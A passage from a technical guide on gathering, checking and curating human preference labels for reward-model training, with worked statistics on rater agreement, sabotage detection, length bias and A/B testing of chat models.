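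This method partly conflicts with the advice to stay on-policy. The varied answers come from a single model, but it would rarely write some of them without the special request. To correct a model's everyday mistakes, a developer should have raters compare its ordinary answers. Those answers are less useful for learning what different groups of users want, because they may never include the options the groups disagree about.

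### Recording the judgment

The quickest judgment is a choice between two answers, and the standard training losses use only that choice. Many developers still ask how strong the preference is. HelpSteer3 raters had six options, from "much better" to "slightly better" in each direction, and could also reject both answers as invalid, but they couldn't declare a tie. Ruling out ties forces raters to look for small differences, but it also produces arbitrary labels when there are none. When one rater slightly preferred the first answer and another slightly preferred the second, the ratings could still average to a tie, and Wang and colleagues left such pairs out of reward-model training.

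How strongly raters say they prefer an answer may also depend on who trained them. Scale AI supplied the HelpSteer3 raters for general, science and coding tasks, and they most often called one answer "better". Another company, Translated, supplied the raters for tasks in other languages, and their ratings clustered around "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the two companies may have trained raters to be more or less decisive, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. A developer who gives extra weight to strong preferences could end up favoring one vendor's labels.

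Scoring each answer separately gives more information than only comparing answers. HelpSteer3 raters scored each answer on five qualities, using five-point scales, before comparing them. With scores like these, a developer can find pairs in which the more accurate answer lost because it was badly written. Scores also convert easily into preference pairs. Lambert describes the usual method, which takes the highest-scoring answer to a prompt as the chosen one and a random lower-scoring answer as the rejected one. However, scoring takes longer, and one person's 4 may be another's 3, a problem that direct comparison avoids.

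Raters can also explain their judgments in writing. The NVIDIA guide set a length of 50 to 250 words for explaining the helpfulness of each answer and another 10 to 50 for the final preference. In Community Alignment, 44% of the judgments came with an explanation. A sentence of explanation usually shows whether the rater spotted a factual error or misread the question, which the label alone doesn't show. Writing an explanation may take longer than making the judgment, so a developer with a small budget might ask for explanations on only a sample of pairs.

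When labeling conversations, annotators usually see the whole conversation but judge only the last answer. HelpSteer3 did this, with an average of 3.5 earlier turns. The team had replaced ChatGPT's original turns with text from its own pool of models, so a user's next message could seem to respond to something the assistant hadn't written. The team read about a hundred of these conversations and concluded that such mismatches were rare.

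If raters judge every turn, the conversation normally continues from the answer they chose, and each conversation produces several labels. The developer then needs to keep a model running while they work. A single rating of a whole conversation can reveal problems that build up gradually, such as an assistant giving way a little more each time the user objects, but it doesn't identify which answer should change. In an early Anthropic interface that Lambert reproduces, raters chose between two answers as they chatted and could also rate the whole conversation.

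### Choosing the raters

About 40 contractors produced the 2022 InstructGPT labels, few enough for the researchers to work closely with them. Much larger workforces have since become normal. For example, more than 6,400 people worked on HelpSteer3's 40,476 comparisons.

Developers can hire large numbers of crowd workers without special qualifications to judge whether an everyday answer is clear and polite, but these workers need supervision. Wang and colleagues partly blame the poor data in early public datasets on weak quality control over crowd workers and volunteers. For harder material, they required annotators to have a relevant degree for science, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for other languages. They also note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists in 2025, even though they had the strongest models available to do the labelling instead.

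HelpSteer3's raters lived in 77 countries and regions, but 85% of those who judged general tasks were in the United States, Britain or Canada. The coding raters were more dispersed, with 25% in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt. Where raters live hardly matters for code, since a program that crashes in one country will also crash in another. It matters more for general tasks, because what people consider polite or too personal varies between places.

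An expert can tell whether an answer about drug doses is correct, but has no special authority on whether a reply to a grieving person should mention God. For questions like that, developers can ask a sample of the public. The Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries as the survey, sampled to balance age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged the same answers for 2,582 of the prompts, so developers can see how opinion divides.

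The survey results suggest that recruiting raters in more countries isn't enough. Every combination of positions on the two scales, such as secular and security-minded, had substantial support within each country. A model adjusted to the average Brazilian would therefore still suit many Brazilians badly. A developer needs enough raters from each country to represent the people who disagree with its majority.

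Choosing raters well can't make up for showing them similar answers, as PRISM, a public dataset from 2024, shows. Its creators recruited a demographically balanced group, had them discuss values, and showed them answers from 21 models. Zhang and colleagues consider it the most diverse public preference dataset before their own. But when they trained models on PRISM's original answers, none of the standard methods could reliably steer a model along either scale of values. *PLURAL* adds that PRISM leans heavily towards Western countries. The PLURAL dataset has about 18,000 rows each for India and Brazil, fewer than the 54,000 for India and 33,000 for Brazil that its creators extracted from Community Alignment.

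### Project Lily: real prompts, paid judgments

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, describes how OpenAI collects labels on ChatGPT's answers. Cox saw instruction guides, the rating system and real prompts. OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors, who pick tasks from a dashboard. For each task, they read a real user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation, summarise what they think the user is asking for, and then rate and critique several ChatGPT answers.

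One guide defines an excellent response as one that shows an understanding of the user's intent, gives accurate help, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The documents also show contractors working to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less inclined to present itself as human. These instructions overlap with the Model Spec but leave raters to decide how much warmth is appropriate.

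It is sensible to have contractors summarize the user's request before they judge the answers, because raters can misread prompts they didn't write. Writing down an interpretation makes a contractor less likely to favor whichever answer reads best. It also helps a reviewer tell later whether the contractor misunderstood the request or judged the answers badly. Contractors sometimes also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which helps them judge whether an answer suits that person but is also one reason the project raises privacy concerns.

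This is preference labelling, not product analytics, even though the prompts come from a product. The contractor is a paid outsider who follows written instructions, sees several answers to the same prompt, and rates them to improve the model. The ratings rank the answers, so a developer can turn them into preference pairs. The procedure Cox describes uses only the user's question, not whether the user liked the original answer, copied it or closed the window. Even if the user had clicked thumbs-up on a flattering reply, a contractor following the guide could still rank it last.

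### A small budget, and what a second rating buys

Suppose a developer has 5,000 prompts and wants raters to compare two pairs of answers for each, or 10,000 pairs in total. If a rating takes six minutes and raters earn $30 an hour, each rating costs $3, and rating every pair once takes 1,000 hours and costs $30,000. Specialists who earn $90 an hour and need 15 minutes per pair would cost $22.50 per rating, or $225,000 for the same job.

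The developer could spend another $30,000 on a second rating for every pair. If every pair has a correct label, each rater chooses it 80% of the time, and raters make their mistakes independently, then two raters will both be right on 64% of pairs and both wrong on 4%. They will therefore agree on 68% of pairs, and the label they agree on will be correct 94% of the time.

| Plan | Ratings | Cost | Labelled pairs | Correct labels |
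|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rating per pair | 10,000 | $30,000 | 10,000 | 80% |
| Two ratings, keeping only agreements | 20,000 | $60,000 | 6,800 | 94% |
| Two ratings, with a third to settle disagreements | 23,200 | $69,600 | 10,000 | 90% |
| One rating each for twice as many pairs | 20,000 | $60,000 | 20,000 | 80% |

For the same $60,000, the developer can have 6,800 fairly reliable labels or 20,000 less reliable ones. The larger set is often better for training a reward model, because random errors partly cancel out across many pairs and the extra pairs cover more kinds of request. Keeping only pairs on which labelers agree also removes the close calls, where guidance is most useful to a model. The smaller set is better for testing, where wrong labels would make a good model look bad.

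The assumption that raters make independent mistakes is optimistic. If the guide is unclear about when a warning becomes a lecture, two raters may misread it in the same way, so their agreement doesn't show that the label is correct. A response's length or confident wording can also mislead both raters. A second rating can catch lapses of attention, but an expert or a clearer guide is more likely to fix errors that raters share.

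Questions of value may have no correct label. If 70% of the public would choose one answer and 30% the other, two raters can disagree without either making a mistake. Measuring the split takes many more ratings. Ten per pair would cost $30, and the estimate would still typically be off by about 14 percentage points. A developer can afford that for a few hundred important questions, but hardly for all 10,000 pairs.

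A cheaper plan is to rate every pair once and a random 1,000 of them twice. This adds $3,000 and lets the developer estimate how often raters agree, to within about three percentage points. Double ratings are best collected at the start of the project, so that the developer can use disagreements in the first week to find which instructions to rewrite before spending most of the money. Lambert describes a typical vendor contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with the early ones used for calibration and more likely to be discarded. Such a contract might cost around $500,000 even at the smaller end, since the price covers much more than raters' time.

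## Curating preference labels

Suppose the vendor has delivered the 10,000 rated pairs. Some prompts will appear twice, some pairs will contain nearly identical answers, and some raters will have clicked without reading. Curation means finding these problems and deciding which labels to keep. Chalkidis found that leading developers document their data filtering as poorly as their choice of prompts, so most of the evidence on curation comes from public datasets.

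### From raw labels to a training set

| Step | Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates and near-identical answers | Compare the text of prompts and answers | Raters split evenly on many pairs, or a few prompts dominate |
| Insert test items with known answers | Score each rater on them | A rater does no better than a coin toss |
| Rate some pairs twice | Measure agreement beyond chance | Agreement drops in one week or on one topic |
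| Balance topics | Compare each topic's share before and after every filter | The model gets worse at a topic that a filter thinned out |
| Remove benchmark items | Search for long word sequences shared with public tests | The model does much better on public tests than on new questions |
| Hold out data for evaluation | Split the data by prompt, so that no prompt is on both sides | The reward model does much better on held-out pairs than on fresh ones |

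A model learns something useful from a preference pair only if the two answers differ in a way that matters. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, used a reward model to score both answers in every pair of five public datasets. In HelpSteer2, an earlier human-rated dataset from NVIDIA, the two scores were usually close. In a dataset of code, some pairs contained two programs that did the same thing, but the chosen one had more comments. A model trained on such pairs learns to write comments, whether or not users want them.

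Exact duplicates are easy to find. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) discarded a pair if another had the same conversation, chosen answer and rejected answer. This rule allows the same prompt to appear with different answers, which is often useful. Djuhera and colleagues kept only one pair per prompt, because one of their datasets contained much of another.

Test items are pairs in which one answer is obviously better, mixed in with the ordinary work. A rater who clicks at random has about a 5% chance of getting at least 8 out of 10 right, and a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 out of 20. A careful rater who is right 95% of the time will almost always pass either test. Experts should agree on the answers, because a test that depends on taste will remove raters for having unusual opinions.

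If questions from benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, get into the training data, a high score may only show that the model remembers them. Liu and colleagues removed pairs that shared a sequence of 13 words with any opening prompt in the benchmarks they used. About 23% of the matches were false alarms. They later searched both prompts and answers for shared sequences as short as five words, using a language model to rule out common phrases. They found no further contamination, although a search for matching words can miss a reworded question.

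The developer in the budget example should hold out pairs on which two raters agreed. Because 20% of single ratings are wrong, even a perfect reward model would appear only 80% accurate if tested on them.

### How much raters agree

Two raters who agree on 78 of 100 pairs may seem reliable, but they would have agreed on about half of the pairs by clicking at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

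kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose one rater picks the first answer 60% of the time and the other picks it 55% of the time. If their choices were unrelated, both would pick the first answer on 0.60 × 0.55 = 33% of pairs and the second on 0.40 × 0.45 = 18%, so they would agree on 51% of pairs by chance. If they actually agree on 78%, kappa is (0.78 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.55. A kappa of 0 means that raters agree no more than chance predicts, and 1 means that they always agree.

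The correction matters most when raters favour one side. If both raters had picked the first answer 85% of the time, chance agreement would be 74.5%, and the same 78% would give a kappa of only 0.14. Some raters habitually click the answer on the left, so developers should randomise the order of the answers and check how often each rater picks each side.

Published agreement rates measure different things:

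| Dataset | What the figure compares | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Raters with one another | About 73% |
| UltraFeedback | People with ratings by GPT-4 | 59–68% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, objective pairs | People without AI tools with the project's verified labels | 81% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, subjective pairs | The same | 76% |

If the InstructGPT raters saw the answers in random order, chance agreement was about 50% and their kappa was about 0.46. None of these figures is a good target for a new project, because agreement depends heavily on how hard the pairs are to judge. A developer could reach 95% agreement by choosing only pairs with one terrible answer. Tracking agreement on similar pairs from one delivery to the next is more informative.

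### Carelessness and real differences in values

Kappa doesn't show why raters disagree. Giving raters the same pair of responses again a few weeks later can help explain it. A rater who switches sides was probably careless or found the choice too close to call. If two raters who disagreed both repeat their original choices, they probably have different standards. Careless mistakes also tend to be scattered across topics, while differences in values cluster on subjects such as religion and may correlate with raters' age or country. Written explanations can also help separate mistakes ("I missed the wrong date") from preferences ("I don't want a lecture"), which call for different responses.

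Suppose a user has decided to buy a stock and asks how to place the order. Seven of ten raters prefer the answer with a sentence about the risk, and three prefer the one without it. The developer can take the majority vote, drop the pair, or keep the seven-to-three split.

A majority vote produces one pair, with the warning chosen. This is sensible if the other three raters misread the question. If they understood it and didn't want the warning, the vote discards their opinion, and the reward model learns from this pair as if everyone had agreed.

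Dropping a pair when the choice is close avoids a wrong label but leaves the model without guidance on such cases. Liu and colleagues prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those an annotator couldn't decide on. They acknowledge that their procedure may not fully capture minority preferences.

To keep the split, the developer trains on seven labels for the warning and three against it. The reward model then learns the 70% majority accurately, but a policy trained with a weak KL penalty may still include the warning almost every time, as in the savings example. To serve both groups, the developer also needs to record who preferred which answer, or what in the conversation indicates which answer a user wants.

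Keeping the split may cause another problem. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues found that reward models trained on opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant patterns such as text format. They describe this finding as under-studied, but it is plausible. If the content of the answers no longer predicts which one is preferred, the model may rely on formatting instead.

The best way to handle disagreement between annotators depends on its cause. Majority votes suit questions of fact, but disagreements that reflect differences in values are worth keeping in the data. Pairs whose answers barely differ can be removed.

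### How length and formatting get into labels

Lambert's *Beyond "Just Style"* gives an example from Tülu 3, a family of open models. Before preference training, a model answered "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" in four paragraphs. Afterwards, it used numbered lists, bullet points and bold headings, and gave similar information at much greater length, even though the developers had used a version of DPO designed to control length.

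Lambert explains that people often prefer longer answers because they seem more thorough and trustworthy, especially at a glance. Sometimes they are more thorough. Starling Beta, a 2024 model, wrote longer answers after preference training and also rose ten places in Arena, a public ranking based on users' choices. A developer therefore shouldn't assume every win for a longer answer is a mistake.

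The simplest test for length bias is to count how often the longer answer wins. A high share is a reason to look further, but doesn't prove bias. A better test is to pad some good answers with sentences that add no information, then show both versions to raters or the reward model. If the padded version wins more than half the time, there is a bias toward length. Turning plain paragraphs into bullet points without changing the words tests for formatting bias in the same way.

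Suppose that an answer with 100 words of padding beats the original 62% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, that win rate means the 100 extra words are worth about 0.49 points. Now suppose that another answer is 100 words longer than its rival and leads it by 0.69 points, which gives it a 67% chance of winning. Subtracting 0.49 for length leaves a lead of 0.20, or a 55% chance, so most of its advantage came from length. According to Lambert, AlpacaEval and a similar test, WildBench, also use linear corrections for length.

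A developer can instead balance the data by keeping equal numbers of pairs in which the longer and the shorter answer won. This is easy, but it discards labels and penalises topics on which long answers are better. Balancing within each topic reduces the second problem.

Reward models need their own test because they can exaggerate a bias in the labels. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model prefers a correct answer to a slightly wrong one when the correct answer is better presented, when both have the same style, and when the wrong answer is better presented. A leading open reward model with 70 billion parameters picked the correct answer 92%, 80% and 54% of the time, respectively. An older model with 27 billion parameters scored 42% in the last condition, below the 50% expected by chance. The main 8-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained on curated data scored 97%, 95% and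 86.5%.

### Filtering five public datasets

Djuhera and colleagues tested how much curation can improve existing preference data. They used DPO to train the same models on each of five public datasets, with the same settings, so that any differences in results came from the data. The largest dataset, TuluDPO, had about 273,000 pairs and gave the best average results.

A language model rated every prompt for topic, difficulty and clarity, and a reward model called FsfairX scored the answers. In four of the five datasets, FsfairX gave the rejected answer the higher score in 20–30% of pairs. Some of these disagreements may be FsfairX's mistakes rather than wrong labels, and FsfairX had been trained partly on UltraFeedback, one of the five datasets. With a Llama model of 8 billion parameters, removing the disputed pairs raised the average score on 14 benchmarks for every dataset, by between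 0.5 and 1.5 points.

The researchers then combined the five datasets into a new one, UltraMix. They kept pairs whose prompt was clear and not very easy, and whose chosen answer FsfairX scored above the rejected one. They dropped the quarter of these pairs with the lowest-scoring chosen answers. For the code dataset, they kept only the top fifth so that code wouldn't make up too much of the mix. After removing duplicate prompts, they had 170,000 pairs.

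Training on this version gave only slightly better results overall than training on TuluDPO, and worse results on coding and following precise instructions. The filters had changed the mix of topics. Requests for information had fallen from 38% of TuluDPO to 31% of the new set, and reasoning tasks from 9% to under 6%. The researchers added 17,000 pairs, mainly in mathematics and code, and then 3,000 information and reasoning pairs with less polished prompts but high-scoring answers.

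| Training data | Pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 0 | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 273,000 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix, first version | 170,000 | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| With more mathematics and code | 187,000 | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| With more information and reasoning | 190,000 | 56.0 | 62.1 |

The final version also beat TuluDPO, the best existing dataset, on six other models, with 30% fewer pairs. It is largely a pruned copy of TuluDPO, which is the source of about 81% of its data.

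No single filter was enough. When the researchers applied only the FsfairX filter to the combined data, the Llama model scored 51.7, below the 54.0 it reached with unfiltered TuluDPO. Filtering only for clear prompts gave 53.3. The FsfairX filter had improved each dataset separately, so a developer can't assume that a filter will still help after the data changes. Stricter filtering can also lower scores. On HelpSteer3, removing pairs where FsfairX's ranking contradicted the preference label raised the Llama model's average by 0.7 points, but keeping only pairs with a large gap between the FsfairX scores lowered it by 1.1.

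The 14 benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and instruction following. They show that the filters made models more capable, but they don't measure whether people prefer the models' answers.

### Skywork-Reward-V2: a little human work, a lot of automatic filtering

Liu and colleagues collected a much larger set of 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and used it to train reward models. Language models had written at least part of the text in over 99% of the pairs. In a test with an early version of the collection, a model trained on the small starting set plus 12 million uncurated pairs did no better than one trained on the starting set alone.

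In the project's first stage, people verified labels. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the researchers, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. Each label cost $0.10 to $0.70. Before an annotator saw a pair, a language model described the task, assessed how objective and controversial it was, and wrote guidelines for that pair. Annotators could use search engines and language models to check facts or run code, but had to make the final decision themselves.

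The researchers called the human-verified labels "gold" and labels from language models "silver". They repeated the following cycle eight times:

1. They trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones.
2. For each gold pair, they looked for similar pairs in the unverified data. They retrieved up to eight if the reward model had got the gold pair wrong, four if it was right with 60% confidence, and one if it was right with 95% confidence.
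3. Several language models labelled the new pairs, using similar gold pairs as examples, and the researchers combined their votes.

This focused the work on the kinds of questions that were difficult for the reward model. By the end of the stage, the researchers had processed about a million pairs.

The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human labelling. A pair stayed if its original label matched the prediction of the best reward model from the first stage. Otherwise, language models judged it again with gold examples. The researchers also trained a separate reward model on gold labels alone, and kept pairs whose original label matched the output of this gold model and of either the best reward model or the language models. About 5 million pairs passed this filter without new labelling. The final curated set contained 26 million pairs.

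The filters discarded 14 million pairs. In many of them, the filters had rated the rejected answer higher, so Liu and colleagues tried swapping the two answers and training on the result. When people checked a random sample, their judgments matched the filters' ratings on 86% of the kept pairs and 92% of the swapped ones. But Liu and colleagues warn that they didn't verify the swapped pairs thoroughly, and some may be wrong.

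The best model trained on the 26 million curated pairs had 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 across seven reward-model benchmarks. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. Adding the swapped pairs raised the new model's average to 88.6.

Experiments with the early version of the data show how much the human labels contributed. The table gives the average benchmark score after eight rounds of the first stage:

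| What the researchers did with the data | Score |
|---|---|
| Used it unfiltered | 72.2 |
| Filtered it with language models and a reward model, without human guidance | 74.2 |
| The same, and swapped the discarded pairs | 74.5 |
| Filtered it with human guidance | 79.0 |
| The same, and swapped the discarded pairs | 83.0 |

Swapping the labels of discarded pairs added 4 points with human guidance but only 0.3 without it. A discarded pair is worth reusing only if the filtering method gives good reason to think its label was backwards.

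Checking labels also worked better when annotators had more information and tools. The researchers started from a reward model that scored 71.0 and compared three ways of having people check labels. The score rose to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, to 72.1 when they also had the language model's description and guidelines, and to 74.2 when they could also use search engines and AI tools. The annotators worked on a different set of pairs each time, and the choice of set alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points. That could explain the 0.4-point gain from unaided checking, but the 3.2-point gain from the full procedure is too large to be explained this way.

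Better reward models also produced better chat models. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Llama model that had averaged 33.2 on four chat tests. Its average rose to 34.4 with the better of two earlier Skywork reward models and to 40.9 with the new one.

These results are strongest for questions with clear answers. About three-quarters of the pairs were objective, and the researchers suspect that benchmarks also favour pairs with an obvious winner. A high benchmark score doesn't show that a reward model handles questions on which reasonable people disagree.

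### Raters who use AI or choose the worst answer

On September 22, 2026, 404 Media published *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an investigation into contractors who had secretly let AI do their rating. Cox spoke to three people working on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand contractors. One admitted using AI and shared what they said was their termination letter, which questioned the "authenticity" of their work. Another said that people used AI "all the time" and that companies regularly fired people for it. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. Nobody has published figures on how common the practice is.

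A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, said they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The contractor doubted this made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too. Cox doesn't say whether any of the contractor's work was for OpenAI.

On common topics, a small share of bad labels probably won't change which answer the reward model scores higher. Suppose 80% of careful raters prefer answer A to answer B. If 10% of all labels are random, A's share falls to 77%, and its lead in the reward model's score falls from 1.39 to 1.21. If a saboteur supplies that 10% and always picks B, A's share falls to 72% and its lead to 0.94. Sabotage reduces the lead by more than twice as much as random clicking, but A still scores higher. Bad labels are a greater danger on specialised work, where there may be few raters. If one of only three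 raters for a language always picks the worse answer, A's share drops to 53%, and the reward model learns almost nothing from the comparison.

Test items catch both behaviours, since a random rater gets about half of them right and a saboteur gets nearly all of them wrong. They need to look like ordinary tasks, or a saboteur will answer them honestly. Having careful colleagues rate the same items also helps, because a random rater's kappa with them will be close to zero and a saboteur's will be negative. Developers can also train a reward model without one rater's labels and check how often that rater disagrees with it. Someone with unusual but sincere values may stand out too, so a reviewer should read that person's explanations before removing the labels.

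Raters who copy a chatbot's choices are harder to detect. A chatbot will usually pass easy test items, and two raters who use the same chatbot will agree with each other, so kappa may even rise as the labels become less human. The dataset then picks up the chatbot's biases and mistakes, including any bias toward long answers, and the developer has paid human wages for labels a machine could have produced cheaply. Those labels may also be of little use. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, filtering with language models alone improved a reward model by only 0.1 points.

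The instructions that Cox obtained tell reviewers to look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI, and tasks that contractors finish very quickly. Reviewers must judge the overall pattern, because honest people also work fast and use dashes. The instructions forbid AI-detection software, which they describe as unreliable. They also tell reviewers not to explain their suspicions to contractors, because contractors could then learn what to hide. Developers could add test items that popular chatbots tend to get wrong, and compare each rater's choices with those of several chatbots.

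Developers can allow AI tools instead of banning them. The Skywork annotators did their best work with AI tools, but they used them openly, under written rules, and remained responsible for the decision. A developer who allows this should record which tools the rater used on each pair. Storing a rater ID with every label is also essential. If a rater turns out to have cheated for months, the developer can then replace only that person's labels.

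## What product analytics measures, and why a logged reaction is not a preference label

The checks on preference labels work because the developer chose the raters, picked the pairs and wrote the instructions. In a chat product, the developer doesn't choose which users click thumbs-up or give them instructions for rating. A product team can still learn a lot from these users, such as whether a new version draws more complaints than the old one. But a team that treats their clicks as preference labels can release the worse of two versions.

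### What a product records

A thumbs click provides very little data. GitLab's *Phase 1 DAP User Feedback*, a plan for thumbs buttons in the company's Duo assistant for software developers, adds only two fields, the direction of the thumb and the time of the click, to the data that GitLab already collects on each chat. Other signals don't require a button, and each has a usual interpretation and at least one other possible explanation.

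| Signal | Usual reading | Another explanation | A decision it can inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs or emoji reaction | The user liked or disliked the answer | The user was rating the whole conversation, or saying goodbye | Whether to release a new version |
| Retry | The answer was poor | The user wanted a second idea | Which kinds of request need work |
| Edit | The answer contained mistakes | The user added details that only they knew | Which mistakes to fix first |
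| Copied text | The answer was useful | The user pasted it elsewhere to check it | Whether to build an export button |
| Follow-up message | The user was interested | The first answer left something out | How long answers should be |
| Return visit | The product is valuable | The user had more work that week | Whether to keep a feature |
| Cancellation | The product disappointed | The user's project ended | What to charge |

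Teams turn these events into exactly defined metrics. *SkillChain* (2026), which describes a shopping assistant that works from images, uses the share of sessions in which the user scrolls to the end of an answer and the average time spent on the page, in seconds. Time on the page helps separate careful reading from fast scrolling, though a confusing answer can also keep someone there for a long time.

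The same signal can mean different things in different products. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta develops the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One signal Meta uses is whether the user sends another message within ten minutes, which it treats as a sign that the answer was engaging. In a product that gives tax advice, another message might mean that the first answer was incomplete.

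These ambiguities matter less for product decisions than for training. To decide whether to keep a feature, a team compares averages over thousands of users and doesn't need to know whether any particular answer was good. Misread signals do little harm if they are equally common with and without the feature. In training, the developer uses the signal to choose which answers the model should give more often, so a misread signal can make worse answers more likely.

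### Having a model sort the conversations

Conversations show what users were trying to do, which clicks and visits don't. But there are too many conversations for people to read, and users often share private matters in them, so companies have language models sort the conversations.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model removed personal information, then another model assigned each message to one of 24 categories, such as translation or how-to advice. This second model also saw the ten preceding messages, because a request like "10 more" is unclear without context. The researchers saw only the categories, not the messages themselves. They excluded business accounts, logged-out users, users who gave their age as under 18, and anyone who had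 opted out of sharing messages for training.

Nearly 80% of the conversations involved practical guidance, writing or looking for information. Only 4.2% of messages were about programming. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Figures like these help a company decide what to build, but they don't measure the quality of answers. Technical help, for instance, fell from 12% of use to around 5% in a year. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers had moved to other tools, such as coding agents, which would explain the drop without ChatGPT having become worse at code.

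With a fixed list of categories, researchers can miss uses that they didn't think of. Anthropic's tool Clio builds its categories from the conversations instead. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the main steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by the task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. Software turns the summaries into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings, and groups neighbouring ones into clusters.
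3. A language model writes a title and description for each cluster. The system discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations.
4. A language model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information. The rest go into a hierarchy, from broad categories down to narrow ones.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes an attack that extracts private information from this kind of analysis, so Clio's privacy steps do not guarantee privacy.

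Web and mobile app development was the largest category in a million conversations with Claude, at over 10%. Clio also found thousands of narrower uses, including interpreting dreams and running fantasy role-playing games. For ChatGPT, the figure for programming was 4.2%. The difference is partly due to how uses were counted, but Chatterji and colleagues also think the two products attract different people. Developers therefore can't assume that another company's usage figures describe their own users.

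Models can also classify how satisfied users seem. In the ChatGPT study, a model used the user's next message to classify each exchange as good, bad or unknown. Good exchanges were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024, and more than four times as common by July 2025. The ratio was over seven for self-expression, which includes chitchat and role-play, but 2.7 for technical help. People who are chatting often reply warmly, while someone whose code works may just close the window, so these ratios don't show that ChatGPT was better at conversation than at technical problems.

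It is also unclear how well anyone can judge satisfaction from a transcript. Thoughtful Technologist's blog post *How People Use ChatGPT*, which shares the study's title, reports from the study's appendix that the researchers checked their classifiers on 149 public conversations. The people who labelled these conversations agreed moderately on topics (kappa 0.46) but hardly at all on the quality of the interaction (kappa 0.13), so their quality labels provide no firm standard for testing the model.

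People agree much better when they look for praise and complaints in the text. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 public conversations for positive feedback, negative feedback or none, with a kappa of 0.74. They counted a message as negative if the user rephrased the request, pointed out an error or asked for missing information. More than half of users' later messages contained feedback, mostly negative, so follow-up messages are a far richer source of feedback than thumbs ratings. Feedback was harder to detect automatically. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of those it flagged contained none. Newer models may well do better.

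### Working through an A/B test

Suppose a company wants to decide whether to release a new version of its chat model. It assigns users at random to the old or new version until each version has given 100,000 answers. Users click thumbs-up on 2,000 of the old version's answers (2.0%) and 2,200 of the new version's (2.2%).

The difference could be luck. To check, analysts divide it by its standard error, which is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce:

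z = (2.2% − 2.0%) / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/100,000 + 1/100,000))

Here p is the combined click rate of the two versions, 2.1%. The standard error is 0.064 percentage points, so z is about 3.1. If the two versions had the same true click rate, a gap this large would occur about 0.2% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 0.07 to 0.33 percentage points.

Because the company assigned users to versions at random, both groups should contain similar shares of impatient people, hard questions and slow phones. The company can therefore conclude that the new version caused the increase in thumbs-ups.

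The company can't conclude that the answers got better, because the new version may be more accurate or may just be friendlier or faster. It also can't tell which answers drew the extra clicks. Users would probably have clicked on about 2,000 answers anyway, and nothing in the log marks the other 200. Some kinds of answer may have got worse while others attracted enough new clicks to hide it.

A live test at Meta shows that positive reactions can rise while judged quality falls. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of the Meta AI chatbot on at least a million prompts each. Two were trained partly to attract "Love" reactions, a heart emoji that users can attach to an answer. The version trained more strongly for this received 28% more hearts than the baseline, but its helpfulness score, from a reward model trained on expert annotators'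 comparisons, fell by 16%. That score is an estimate, but a team that looked only at hearts would have released the version that experts would probably have liked least.

The formula for z treats every answer as independent, which is rarely true. One enthusiastic user may click on ten answers, and companies usually randomise users rather than answers. In a test described in *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026), a design tool used each person's permanent ID to sort users into 1,000 buckets, then gave 100 buckets one version and 100 buckets the other, so nobody switched between the two. With this kind of assignment, answers from the same user are correlated, and the variance grows by a factor of:

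1 + (answers per user − 1) × correlation

If each user in the example receives ten answers, a correlation of 0.1 among one user's clicks makes the factor 1.9 and lowers z from 3.1 to 2.3. A correlation of 0.2 lowers it to 1.9, just below the usual threshold of 1.96. Han and colleagues treated their prompts as independent. In their test, the version with milder training received 9.7% more hearts, with a z of about 2.1. With five prompts per user and a correlation of only 0.05, z would fall to 1.9, so that result is fragile. The 28% increase has a z of 5.9 and would remain significant after a much larger correction.

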